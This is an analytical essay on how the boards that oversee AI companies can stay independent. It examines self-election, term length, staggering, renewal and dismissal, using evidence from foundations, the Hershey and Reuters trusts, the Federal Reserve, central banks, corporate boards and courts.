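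But Kuhnen found no evidence that investors did better or worse when these ties were stronger. She suggests that two effects may offset each other. Directors who know the manager favour it, but they also learn more about what it is doing, which helps them supervise it. This result is a reason not to treat every past connection as a sign of capture. However, it is an average, which could hide boards that used their connections well and others that harmed investors.

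The lack of dismissals also reflects less badly on fund boards because investors who are unhappy with a manager can sell. People often choose a fund because of its manager, so a board that replaced the manager would be overriding the investors who had decided to stay. People exposed to a dangerous AI model cannot opt out, so the same deference would be harder to excuse in a board that oversees an AI company.

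### Danish foundations that own companies

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Typically, a founder gave a controlling stake to a foundation and wrote a charter stating the foundation's purpose. A foundation has no owners or members to elect its board, so many boards choose their own successors.

In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and were more likely to survive. Earlier studies mostly found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary shareholders.

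Self-election therefore does not inevitably cause a company to decline, even though nobody can replace the people in charge. It is less clear whether the foundations' boards supervise well. Managers may keep their jobs because the owner is patient enough to overlook a bad year, or too comfortable to act. Founders may also be more likely to create foundations when their companies are already sound, which would explain some of the difference in survival.

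Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied how far foundations kept their own boards separate from the management of the companies they owned, and found that companies with more separation tended to perform better. They attribute this to foundation directors behaving more like real owners when they do not also run the company. OpenAI's two boards, by contrast, largely overlap.

Denmark adds outside checks to self-election. A public authority supervises commercial foundations and can dismiss board members in serious cases. A national code recommends terms of two to four years, and boards that do not follow it must explain why. A self-electing board that follows the code still decides whether to renew its own members, but it has to make that decision regularly.

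The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's five directors from among its own members, a task the brewery's founder gave it. The academy has its own priorities, above all supporting research, and choosing only scholars excludes most people with business experience. But neither the brewery's managers nor the sitting directors can decide on their own who joins the board.

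### How Pennsylvania intervened at the Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, set up a trust in the early 1900s to support a school for poor children. According to DuVall (2016), in *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*, the trust owned 30% of the Hershey company's shares and controlled 81% of the votes in 2016. Its ten-member board chose its own successors. No shareholders could vote the members out, and the school's pupils could not supervise them.

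In 2011 a board member, Robert Reese, accused the board of financial irregularities. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* reports that he withdrew the charges when he lost his seat. The board may have had good reasons to let him go, but outsiders could not easily check them.

Pennsylvania's attorney general continued the investigation without Reese and settled it in 2013. The state imposed no penalties but limited the trustees' pay and the number of posts they could hold at related organisations. JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement* (2016) explains that doubts about whether the trust was complying led to a second investigation.

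This time the state looked at excessive spending and how long members had served. Board members customarily left after ten years, but Fortune (2016) reported that three had stayed longer and that the attorney general's office was asking them to step down. Only the board could enforce a custom like this, and its members had the most to lose from enforcing it.

The second settlement, in July 2016, was tougher. Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016) describes a binding ten-year limit, a $110,000 cap on trustees' pay and the departure of three named trustees by the end of the year. Half of the serving trustees had to leave by the end of 2017, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. The state secured these changes without first proving that anyone had broken conflict-of-interest rules, after two earlier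 investigations had cleared the trustees.

The Hershey trust controlled the company, and the company's managers had not gained control of the trust. The complaints were about trustees who paid themselves too much and stayed too long. Self-election can keep a company from choosing trustees but still leave nobody to deal with trustees who serve themselves. Forcing trustees to leave is only a partial remedy, because the board's outlook may not change if the remaining members choose the replacements.

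The attorney general's office had problems of its own. Kathleen Kane, the attorney general, could not sign the 2016 agreement because a court had suspended her law licence while she faced criminal charges, and she was later convicted. LeRoy Zimmerman, who had led the trust's board, was a former state attorney general. In 2002, another attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the trust from selling the company. Many local voters opposed the sale, so it is hard to tell how much he acted to help his campaign rather than to protect the charity.

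An official with these powers can therefore rescue a failing board but also push a healthy one towards whatever is popular. For an AI company's trust, I would still prefer some outside enforcer to none. The 2013 settlement suggests that mild intervention may not work, and the events of 2002 are a reason to let an official act only on breaches of the trust's rules and purpose.

### Outside vetting at Reuters

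The news agency Reuters has tried something between self-election and outside appointment. When Reuters first sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners created a separate body to protect the principles of independence they had adopted in 1941. This body, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, holds a single special share. The company works much like a governance trust, and its directors are called trustees.

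The founders share lets the trustees outvote anyone who, without their approval, acquires 15% of the voting shares or tries to control 30%. The company also needs their consent to sell the news business. The share does not let the trustees elect the company's directors.

A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and the existing trustees decide whether to appoint them. Thomson Reuters (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* describe the committee's members.

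| Members of the nomination committee | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| The trustees' chairman and deputy chairman | The trustees |
| Three other trustees | The trustees' chairman |
| Two people who have usually been judges of the European Court of Human Rights | The trustees' chairman, after consulting the court |
| Two representatives of Thomson Reuters' board | Thomson Reuters |
| Representatives of British and Australian press associations | The press associations |

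The company has only two seats on the search committee, and the judges and press representatives can challenge a candidate who merely suits the existing trustees. In the five-seat example, this would make it harder for the sympathisers to replace departing sceptics with people like themselves. But the trustees' chairman sits on the committee and appoints five of its other members, about half of the total, so the outside members can question his preferred candidate but would find it harder to defeat one.

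The trustees used to rely more on outsiders. The 1997 articles attached to Reuters Founders Share Company's *Memorandum of Association* gave committee seats to the five longest-serving trustees, so the chairman could not choose who filled them. The two human rights appointees had to be acceptable to the European Commission on Human Rights, which then worked alongside the European Court of Human Rights. The trustees could refuse a nominee only on reasonable grounds.

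The same articles protected dissenters. When trustees voted on whether to remove a colleague, anyone who voted against removal received one more vote than all the votes in favour combined, so a single trustee could block it. The rule also applied to changes to the articles, so one trustee could stop the others from weakening the safeguards. Two trustees could make the body vote against any attempt to alter the rights of the founders share.

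Such rules let a small minority preserve the board's powers even when the minority lacks the votes to fill a vacant seat. They also protect a bad trustee who has one ally on the board. They did not protect a dissenter whose five-year term had ended, because another term required a new nomination and majority approval.

Trustees now serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. Nine of the 15 trustees listed in early 2025 had joined in 2023 or later, so the limit appears to produce real turnover. The trustees extended the final term of their chairman, Kim Williams, by twelve months under a one-off rule for exceptional circumstances. Unlike Hershey's overstaying board members, he had a written extension with a fixed end. He then retired, and Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2026) announced that the board had chosen one of its own members, Stephen Toope, to succeed him.

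### How the Reuters trustees used their power

For more than twenty years, Reuters' constitution barred any shareholder from holding more than 15%. Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018) credits the trustees' "absolute refusal" to relax this limit with defeating attacks on Reuters' independence. This account is the trustees' own and does not identify the attackers, but it is plausible because bidders who expect a refusal usually go elsewhere.

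The trustees then gave way in the most important case, when the Canadian information company Thomson offered to buy Reuters in 2007. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would own 53% of the combined business. Under the first of the principles the trustees were supposed to protect, Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". The trustees approved the deal anyway, and it closed in April 2008.

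Journalists' unions were furious. They said the deal was "riding a coach and horses" through the principles (Press Gazette, *Reuters accused of betraying principles*, 2007). In a letter, they asked why anyone should respect the remaining principles if the trustees could set this one aside for a single family (Newswatch, *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism*, 2007).

The trustees thought the sale to Thomson would secure Reuters' finances. Their chairman at the time, Pehr Gyllenhammar, told the Financial Times that "the future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles", a remark repeated in *The Trust Principles* on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff. A later chairman told The Baron (2013) that the trustees could have refused, but that Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". David Ure, a former executive director of Reuters, disputed that the company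 had needed rescuing, although he allowed that the sale may have been right.

I don't think the approval shows that Reuters' management had captured the trustees. One of their principles also required them to maintain Reuters' leading position in the news business, which a failing company could not do. In return for their approval, Woodbridge promised to vote in support of the principles and to get the trustees' consent before selling its shares to anyone who rejected them. But the trustees depended partly on the company for information about its finances, and a board that hears mainly from management may overestimate the harm of refusing. Managers at an AI company could similarly tell its trustees that a delay would ruin the business and let a less careful rival take the lead.

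Later trustees kept some bargaining power. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone. The trustees supported the sale, which included a 30-year contract for the news agency to supply news to the data business. They also gained the right to approve any major transaction involving the agency. Five years earlier, their chairman had said he would recommend using the founders share to block a sale of the agency. The new right therefore formalized a limit that the trustees already intended to defend.

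All the trustees serving in early 2025 had joined in 2016 or later, so everyone who approved the Thomson deal had left the board, but the deal remains in force. Woodbridge now owns about 70% of the company, and the trustees cannot withdraw its status as an approved shareholder as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge.

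## How does term length affect independence?

Long terms make a board harder to take over, because whoever fills its seats has to wait longer for a majority to open. This works only if members stay for most of their terms, and at the US Federal Reserve they usually leave much earlier. Long service also gives members time to learn how the company works and to grow close to the people who run it. Most research on central banks and company boards measures inflation or company performance rather than independence.

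### How long it takes to replace a majority

Suppose a company can fill every seat that opens on its five-member oversight board. If the members serve one-year terms that all end on the same day, the company can replace the whole board within a year. If they serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, the company must wait for three seats to open before its new appointees are a majority, which takes two to three years, depending on how soon the first seat opens.

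On a board with evenly staggered terms, a seat opens every T ÷ n years, where T is the length of a term and n is the number of seats. A majority of m seats takes between (m − 1) × T ÷ n and m × T ÷ n years to open. The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven members with 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years and a majority of four seats takes six to eight years to open.

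| Board | How often a seat opens | Time until a majority of seats has opened | Average time served by sitting members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-year terms ending together | All five every year | Up to 1 year | 6 months |
| Five staggered five-year terms | Every year | 2 to 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Five staggered nine-year terms | Every 1.8 years | 3.6 to 5.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Seven staggered 14-year terms | Every 2 years | 6 to 8 years | 7 years |

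The last column assumes that every member serves exactly one full term.

With staggered terms, the company waits about half a term for a majority, however many seats the board has. The wait is shorter if the board already includes a sympathiser. With one among the five members, the company needs only two more seats, which takes between one and two years as long as the sympathiser's own seat isn't one of the two that come up.

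How quickly members can be replaced matters less if the company they oversee does not fill the seats, as is the case for Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms. Staggered terms also slow replacement equally for everyone, including an outside body that wants to replace members the company picked.

Staggered terms give the most protection when whoever appoints the members will soon leave. US presidents normally serve eight years at most. They take office in January of an odd-numbered year, and Fed governors' terms end in January of even-numbered years, so a president who relied on expired terms alone would wait seven years for a fourth seat. A founder who runs an AI company may still be there in twenty years, and so can wait three years. Staggering would mainly stop such a founder from changing the board in time to win a particular dispute.

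### Early departures from the Federal Reserve

Long, staggered terms help insulate Federal Reserve governors from politics, as the Federal Reserve explains, but few governors serve all 14 years. Conti-Brown (2020), in *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, calls the 14-year term "something of an illusion". Governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.8 years and a median of 5.2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026). Some resigned, and others only served out the rest of someone else's term.

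If seven governors each stay for 6.8 years, a seat opens about once a year. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Federal Reserve Board Vacancy* also reports that one governor leaves in a typical year. At that rate, the fourth seat opens within a single presidential term, after three to four years instead of six to eight.

The table shows how long recent presidents waited for four of their new appointees to sit on the board together. It gives the first month in which this happened, based on governors' service dates.

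| President | Four new appointees on the board | Years after taking office |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter | July 1979 | 2.5 |
| Ronald Reagan | February 1986 | 5.0 |
| George H. W. Bush | Never | – |
| Bill Clinton | November 1997 | 4.8 |
| George W. Bush | August 2002 | 1.5 |
| Barack Obama | May 2012 | 3.4 |
| Donald Trump (first term) | December 2020 | 3.9 |
| Joe Biden | September 2023 | 2.6 |

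None of the presidents who got four appointees onto the board at once had to wait seven years. George W. Bush was the quickest because he inherited two empty seats, and two more governors left within about a year. Clinton took longer, partly because his own appointees kept leaving, including Alan Blinder, who stayed only 19 months.

Reagan's appointees became a majority of the board on 7 February 1986, when the third and fourth took their seats. Until that year most governors had supported the chairman, Paul Volcker, who kept credit tight to hold down inflation. Time magazine reported that on 24 February the board outvoted Volcker by four to three to cut an interest rate. A few hours later one of the new governors, Wayne Angell, suggested a compromise to Volcker, and the board suspended the cut. It voted unanimously for the same cut less than two weeks later, after other countries had lowered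 their rates. The new majority changed what the board was willing to do, but it did not give Reagan four reliable votes.

Low pay may be one reason governors leave early. By Conti-Brown's figures, they earned just under $200,000 in 2019, less than half the average for the presidents of the Fed's regional banks, who tend to stay longer. An oversight board with long terms could have similar trouble keeping members whose main careers are elsewhere.

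When a Federal Reserve governor leaves early, the replacement serves out the rest of the term and may then receive a full one, according to Conversable Economist's *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014). This keeps the end dates evenly spaced. If every replacement received a new 14-year term instead, several terms might eventually end close together. But someone who fills the last two years of a term soon needs the president's goodwill to stay.

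Fed governors can also time their departures to deny a president a seat. By November 2026, Trump had appointed three of the seven governors to their current terms, so one more vacancy could have given him a majority. Jerome Powell, whose term as a governor runs until January 2028, had stayed on the board after his time as chair ended in May, which few former chairs do. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, suggests that Powell and two colleagues may feel more comfortable leaving now that Democrats have won the Senate, which must confirm any replacement. Trump has tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, but the courts have so far blocked him.

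### Turnover at central banks

Economists have used the turnover of governors, who head the central bank in most countries, to judge whether politicians interfere with the bank. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared written rules with practice in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989.

"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992) scored each central bank's law on 16 items. Four of these, worth a fifth of the total score, covered the governor's term, appointment, dismissal and right to hold other government posts. On the term item, a term of more than eight years earned full marks and one of less than four years earned none.

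Actual turnover of central bank governors ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average governor lasted about 13 months. Argentine law set a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Across the whole sample, governors with longer legal terms did stay longer, but the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

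Cukierman and colleagues suggested that independence declines seriously once turnover passes a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or an average stay of four to five years. They chose this range because elections in most countries are at least four years apart. A governor who stays less than four years will usually serve for less time than the government, and has little reason to begin policies that pay off after the next election.

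In developing countries, higher turnover of governors went with higher inflation. The estimates imply that, other things being equal, a country with 10% inflation would have about 19% if governors' average stay fell from four years to two. The evidence for a threshold was weaker. The estimated effect was only somewhat larger above 0.25 changes a year than below it (0.27 against 0.20), though much more certain above. Oversight boards have no election cycle to compare with, so the four-to-five-year figure is not a good guide to how long their terms should be.

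Turnover of central bank governors was low in almost all industrial countries and did not help to explain inflation there. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation, but this was because of legal limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also links low inflation in industrial countries to lending limits and to a clear goal of stable prices. By analogy, a clear right to refuse a model's release may protect an oversight board's decisions more than adding a few years to each term.

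It is also unclear whether high turnover causes inflation or results from it, since a government may blame the governor for rising prices and appoint someone else. Cukierman and colleagues found signs of both, as turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next and inflation predicted later turnover. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job*, used data from 137 countries between 1970 and 2004 and confirmed that inflation makes a governor's replacement more likely. After they accounted for this, turnover no longer had a significant effect on inflation, and they concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. Low turnover is also ambiguous, as it is for the heads of regulators.

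In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) used news reports to classify 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 as politically motivated or not. Interest rates fell and inflation rose after politically motivated changes were announced. Bolhuis and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, who found that early removals and the appointment of government allies raised inflation, while routine replacements at the end of a term did not.

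Deciding which changes were political required judgment, and a government that replaces a governor may also want looser policy for other reasons. But if these findings are right, a short term that is reliably completed could do less harm than a long one that a powerful person can end early. All of these studies use inflation to judge the consequences, and inflation also depends on things like oil prices. It is still closer to a measure of independence than a company's profits would be, because governments often press central banks for the cheap credit that causes inflation.

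### Long service on company boards

Directors need time to learn a business, but they may become reluctant to challenge managers they have worked with for many years. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) looked for the point at which the disadvantages of long service begin to outweigh the benefits. It used the average tenure of outside directors at each of 2,222 large American companies between 1998 and 2010.

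Companies' market value rose with board members' average service up to about ten years and then fell, but the differences were small. An increase in average service from five years to seven was associated with a rise in value of 2.7% of a standard deviation, and a reduction from 13 years to 11 with a rise of 1.3% of a standard deviation. Acquisitions, financial reporting and the chief executive's pay followed the same pattern.

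Struggling companies might find it hard to recruit new directors, in which case poor performance would cause long service rather than the reverse. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at outside directors who died suddenly, since companies cannot plan for such deaths. When a death moved the board's average service away from the ten-year peak, the share price fell by 1.4% over three days relative to its expected level, and when a death moved the average closer to the peak, the price rose by 1%. This makes it more likely that length of service itself affects a company's value.

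This curve does not show how long a safety overseer should serve, since a board that rightly delayed a profitable model might lower the share price. Some of the other results are more relevant because they concern decisions that can require directors to act against management's wishes. *Zombie Boards*, an earlier summary by Huang, reported the same curve for executive pay and for the replacement of chief executives. These results still do not directly measure independence, because a passive board and a satisfied one may both leave the chief executive in place.

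Long service did more harm when the chief executive had been in office for a long time, chaired the board or had founded the company. Short service did more harm when outsiders found the company hard to understand, for example because few analysts followed it. An AI company run by its founder could easily have both problems, because its overseers would need longer than usual to understand the technology, but growing close to management would also do more harm.

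In their research on co-opted directors, Coles and colleagues found that directors who had joined before the chief executive were tougher than those who joined afterwards. A director who has served for twelve years may therefore be the most independent person on the board if the chief executive arrived two years ago. A limit on total service would remove that director, and if the chief executive influences nominations, the replacement will probably be more sympathetic to the chief executive. Limiting how long a director serves alongside the same chief executive would address familiarity more precisely, though it would need an exception for cases where the chief executive is a founder who never leaves.

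### The nine-year guideline

Under Britain's corporate governance code, a director can stay on a board for more than nine years, but the board should explain why it still considers the director independent. The concern is that directors who work with the same managers for years may come to trust them too much, even without a financial tie to them. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, also considers more than nine years excessive because it could compromise a director's independence.

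Huang and Hilary list similar rules in other jurisdictions. Hong Kong sets the limit at nine years unless shareholders vote otherwise, while in France a director loses independent status after twelve years. The European Commission recommends at most three terms or twelve years. The variation suggests that nine years is a convention rather than a point at which researchers have seen directors' behaviour change. Meta's Oversight Board and the Thomson Reuters trustees also have nine-year limits, but theirs are binding.

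The ten-year peak in *Zombie Board* can't be compared directly with the guideline, because the guideline counts one director's total service, while the peak is an average of how long all the outside directors have served so far. If every director left after exactly nine years and the departures were evenly spaced, that average would be about four and a half years. For it to reach ten, directors would have to stay for about twenty. Taken literally, Huang and Hilary's result would favour much longer service than the guideline does, at least for shareholders.

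The nine-year guideline therefore relies mostly on the argument about familiarity. That argument is plausible, but some directors become close to management within a year and others never do. Asking for an explanation lets a company keep a long-serving director who is unusually independent. But the director's colleagues on the board help give that explanation, and they may not be good judges of whether they have all become too comfortable.

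### Short terms when a field changes quickly

A 14-year term is longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Someone finishing such a term now would have started in December 2012, and whoever appointed them could not have known that the job would involve judging large language models. Shorter terms let a board bring in people who understand the current technology, and they limit the harm from a bad appointment.

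*Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths* (Waller and Walsh, 1996) makes a related argument about central banks. It uses a mathematical model to show that long terms reduce the economic disruption caused by surprising election results, but that very long terms do harm if society's preferences change permanently. Similarly, a serious accident might make the public much less willing to accept risks from AI. Board members appointed years earlier could keep applying the old standard, although they might be right to resist a brief panic.

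A board whose members leave after a year or two has to rely on management's account of earlier disputes. Boards can get fresh expertise without such short terms by hiring technical staff or consulting outside specialists, who can change more often than the voting members.

Staggering terms solves part of the problem. If five members with five-year terms all leave together, the new board begins with no experience. If one leaves each year, the remaining four have served for one, two, three and four years when the newcomer arrives. Average experience over a full cycle is two and a half years under both systems, but staggering avoids a board made up entirely of newcomers while still bringing in someone with recent knowledge every year.

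Huang and Hilary note that a single long-serving director may be enough to pass on what a board knows, though poor communication can prevent this. Long-serving directors can pass on their assumptions in the same way. Conti-Brown worries that the longer service of the Fed's regional bank presidents, who are also more likely to have worked at the Fed before, may contribute to groupthink. Appointing outside candidates can reduce that risk if the people who fill the seats want them.

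Staggered terms preserve less institutional memory when members leave early, as several of Anthropic's trustees did. A board with that much turnover needs its own minutes and permanent staff. Without them, the company it oversees will have the only complete record of their dealings.

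## Does the power to renew or remove members make them more compliant?

Judges who need a government's approval to keep their seats tend to favour that government in their rulings. At the European Court of Human Rights, this tendency weakened once judges could no longer serve a second term. But whoever controls the seats on a board may also influence it by dismissing members, leaving seats empty until the board cannot act, or offering members jobs after they leave, and a rule against one of these methods makes the others more useful.

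### What dissent costs a member

A board member who thinks the company is about to do something reckless has to decide whether to vote against it. A simple inequality describes the choice. The member dissents if

B > r × V

B is the dollar value of dissent to the member, including a clear conscience, a good reputation and the chance of preventing harm. The variable r is the added risk of losing the seat, and V is the value of the future service the member would lose with it.

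If a board seat is worth $60,000 a year to a member who expects to serve four more years, future service is worth 4 × $60,000 = $240,000. If dissent raises the risk of losing the seat by 50 percentage points, say from 10% to 60%, it costs the member 0.5 × $240,000 = $120,000 on average. The member will then vote against the company only if dissent is worth more than $120,000 to them.

The stakes vary a lot between boards. For a trustee of Meta's Oversight Board, who earns $200,000 a year, the same rise in risk just before a three-year term would reduce expected pay by $300,000. Someone with a successful career elsewhere may barely notice the loss of $60,000 a year, but may care more about the seat's prestige than its pay. A member with a deciding vote on a binding decision also has more reason to risk dissenting than an adviser whom the company can ignore, because the member's dissent can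 change the result.

The cost changes if the other members decide on renewal. In the table, V is still $240,000 and the added risks are invented.

| Who decides on renewal | Added risk from dissent | Average cost of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 50 points | $120,000 |
| Colleagues who often defer to the company | 20 points | $48,000 |
| Colleagues who ignore the company's wishes | None | Nothing |
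| Colleagues who expect members to challenge the company | Minus 10 points | A gain of $24,000 |
| Nobody, because members serve a single term | None | Nothing |

When colleagues decide whether to renew a member, the member has a reason to please the majority of the board instead of the company. This is an improvement if the majority is independent, but it makes little difference if the company filled the board with sympathisers. Renewal by colleagues can also discourage a member from criticising the board, for example for meeting too rarely.

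If the inequality describes how members actually behave, they should become more deferential as renewal approaches and less deferential when they cannot serve again. Most oversight boards make too few decisions to test this, but courts publish thousands of rulings.

### Judges who could no longer be reappointed

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments and has one judge for each member state. The judge from the state accused of a violation always sits on the case. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could serve another if their government nominated them again. They therefore regularly ruled on complaints against the government that would decide whether to renominate them.

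In June 2010, a treaty amendment replaced renewable terms for judges on the European Court of Human Rights with single nine-year terms. The change applied immediately to sitting judges, so researchers could compare how the same people voted with and without the prospect of reappointment. In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen found that these judges became significantly less likely to side with the state that had nominated them.

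This is unusually good evidence about renewal because it compares the same judges' votes before and after the amendment, so a change in who was chosen cannot explain the difference. The judges did not control the timing either, since Russia had held up the amendment for years by refusing to ratify it. However, the amendment also lengthened terms and changed how the court handled simple cases. The result is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect was not necessarily large.

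*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) found that judges also wrote more separate opinions after the reform. In these opinions, individual judges explain where they differ from the court's judgment or add to its reasoning. More of the opinions criticised the judge's own state, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to describe a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their state on how to fix it. Members of oversight boards can likewise be compliant without changing their votes, by keeping their criticism narrow and polite.

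*Gender and judging revisited* (2024) reports that female judges were more likely than male judges to support the government that appointed them, but only while they could be reappointed. The study attributes this to bias in selection, which makes women's careers more dependent on whoever appoints them. In the inequality, V is higher for someone who would find it harder to get a similar post. A company that wanted a pliable board could therefore choose members with few alternatives and give them renewable terms.

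Members limited to a single term can still sympathise with whoever appointed them. In disputes between foreign investors and governments, each side usually picks one of three arbitrators. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* (Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on these panels, including a study which found that arbitrators chosen by one side wrote 94% of the dissents and never dissented against the side that chose them. Arbitrators hope for more appointments, and each side tries to pick people who will agree with it. But a survey experiment by Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev found that arbitrators favour the side that appointed them even after accounting for this selection.

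### American judges who want another term

In most American states, judges on the highest court must win further terms from voters, the governor or the legislature, depending on the state. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, examined virtually all of these courts' decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that judges who needed reappointment by a governor or legislature were more likely than other judges to vote for litigants from those branches of government, such as state agencies.

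These judges favoured government litigants more as their reappointments approached, but not in their last term before mandatory retirement, when they could not be reappointed. This timing fits the inequality, and a judge who simply agreed with the government would have no obvious reason to agree more often just before a renewal decision.

Shepherd's companion article, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting*, found that judges' rulings also followed the politics of whoever would decide whether they kept their seats. Judges whose retention depended on Republicans tended to rule in line with Republican policy, and those who depended on Democrats tended to rule more liberally. The pattern was strongest where judges ran for re-election with a party label.

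Judges may agree with the people who can renew them partly because voters and politicians tend to choose judges who share their views. Gray, in *The Influence of Legislative Reappointment on State Supreme Court Decision-Making*, tested this explanation in states where the legislature alone decides whether judges stay. The legislature's wishes influenced judges seeking another term, but governors, who had no say in renewal there, had no comparable influence.

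Taking the renewal decision away from politicians does not necessarily free members from pressure. In *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014) examined more than 12,000 decisions in over 2,000 death penalty cases between 1980 and 2006. The pressure to uphold death sentences appeared to be greatest in states where judges face nonpartisan elections. Reformers often favour these elections to keep party politics out of the courts, but the judges still have to satisfy voters. Similarly, a board whose members need public support to stay might become stricter with an unpopular company, whether or not the company deserved it.

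Judges mostly deny that pressure over re-selection affects their rulings. Timmer interviewed 37 sitting state supreme court justices, about a tenth of the total, and they rarely said that it changes outcomes (Judicature (2019)). Voting records are better evidence than these interviews, because few judges would admit to bending a ruling to keep a job, and some may not notice that they have done it. Still, judges know their own courts far better than outsiders do, and a statistical pattern across thousands of cases is weak evidence about any one judge.

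Trustees, who mostly work part-time, may feel this pressure less than full-time judges do. But judges have to give legal reasons for their rulings, and other lawyers will notice a weak argument. A trustee who decides not to challenge a company may never have to explain why.

### How the United States unseated a trade judge

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was the final court for trade disputes between governments. Its seven members could each serve at most two four-year terms, as Good Authority explains. Reappointment required consensus, so any one government could block it.

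In May 2016 the United States announced that it would block a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor whose first term was due to end on 31 May. It openly gave his rulings as the reason. According to Inside Trade's *Debate Erupts Over U.S. Blocking Korean Appellate Body Reappointment* (2016), the US government objected to decisions that, in its view, imposed obligations governments had never accepted.

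No other government openly supported the United States when the WTO discussed the veto on 23 May, according to Raja (2016) in *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB*. In *The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence*, the law professor Charnovitz (2016) called the veto a threat to deny reappointment to any judge whose opinions annoyed American trade officials.

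The United States had a serious argument. Some American trade lawyers agreed that the Appellate Body had repeatedly exceeded its authority, and governments could not easily overturn its rulings. If a court with no legislature above it misreads its mandate, refusing to reappoint its judges may be one of the few ways to correct it. But whether or not the complaint is justified, the remaining judges learn that one powerful government will consider their rulings when deciding whether they can stay.

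The United States held Chang responsible for appeal reports he had issued jointly with two other members, even though the WTO's rules kept individual opinions anonymous.

Secret voting also gives limited protection at the European Union's top court, whose judges serve renewable six-year terms. *Shaping the Bench* (2025) found that governments still replace judges whose ideology they dislike. A company that meets its overseers regularly would probably have even less trouble working out which of them opposed it. Meta's Oversight Board does not name the members who decide a case, but this may hide them from the public better than from people who work with them.

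### Dismissal before the end of a term

A company that can dismiss members at will can punish dissent at any time, not only when a term is about to end. If nothing protects members from dismissal, long terms can make them more cautious because they have more pay to lose. For example, a member paid $60,000 a year with five years left in a seven-year term would lose $300,000 if dismissed, so a 50-percentage-point rise in the risk of dismissal would reduce the member's expected pay by $150,000.

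One solution is to let only a board's other members remove a colleague. Of the 24 international courts that Larsson and colleagues reviewed, most leave the decision to the judges, while six leave it entirely to governments. The European Court of Human Rights requires a two-thirds majority of its judges to remove one. This stops a government from threatening a judge with dismissal, but judges may hesitate to remove a colleague who deserves it, because removal could embarrass the court and harm relations among its judges.

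A for-cause rule limits the reasons for which a member can be removed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had such a rule from its creation in 1914. Its commissioners could be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that her notice said only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

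The law was meant to prevent this kind of dismissal, and a lower court found the dismissal unlawful. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority left open the possibility of protection only at agencies that exercise no executive power (National Law Review).

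On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. A five-to-four majority upheld the governors' for-cause protection and ruled that the president must follow a proper procedure before removing one (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the government's position would let a president remove a governor for any reason, without prior notice or court review (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

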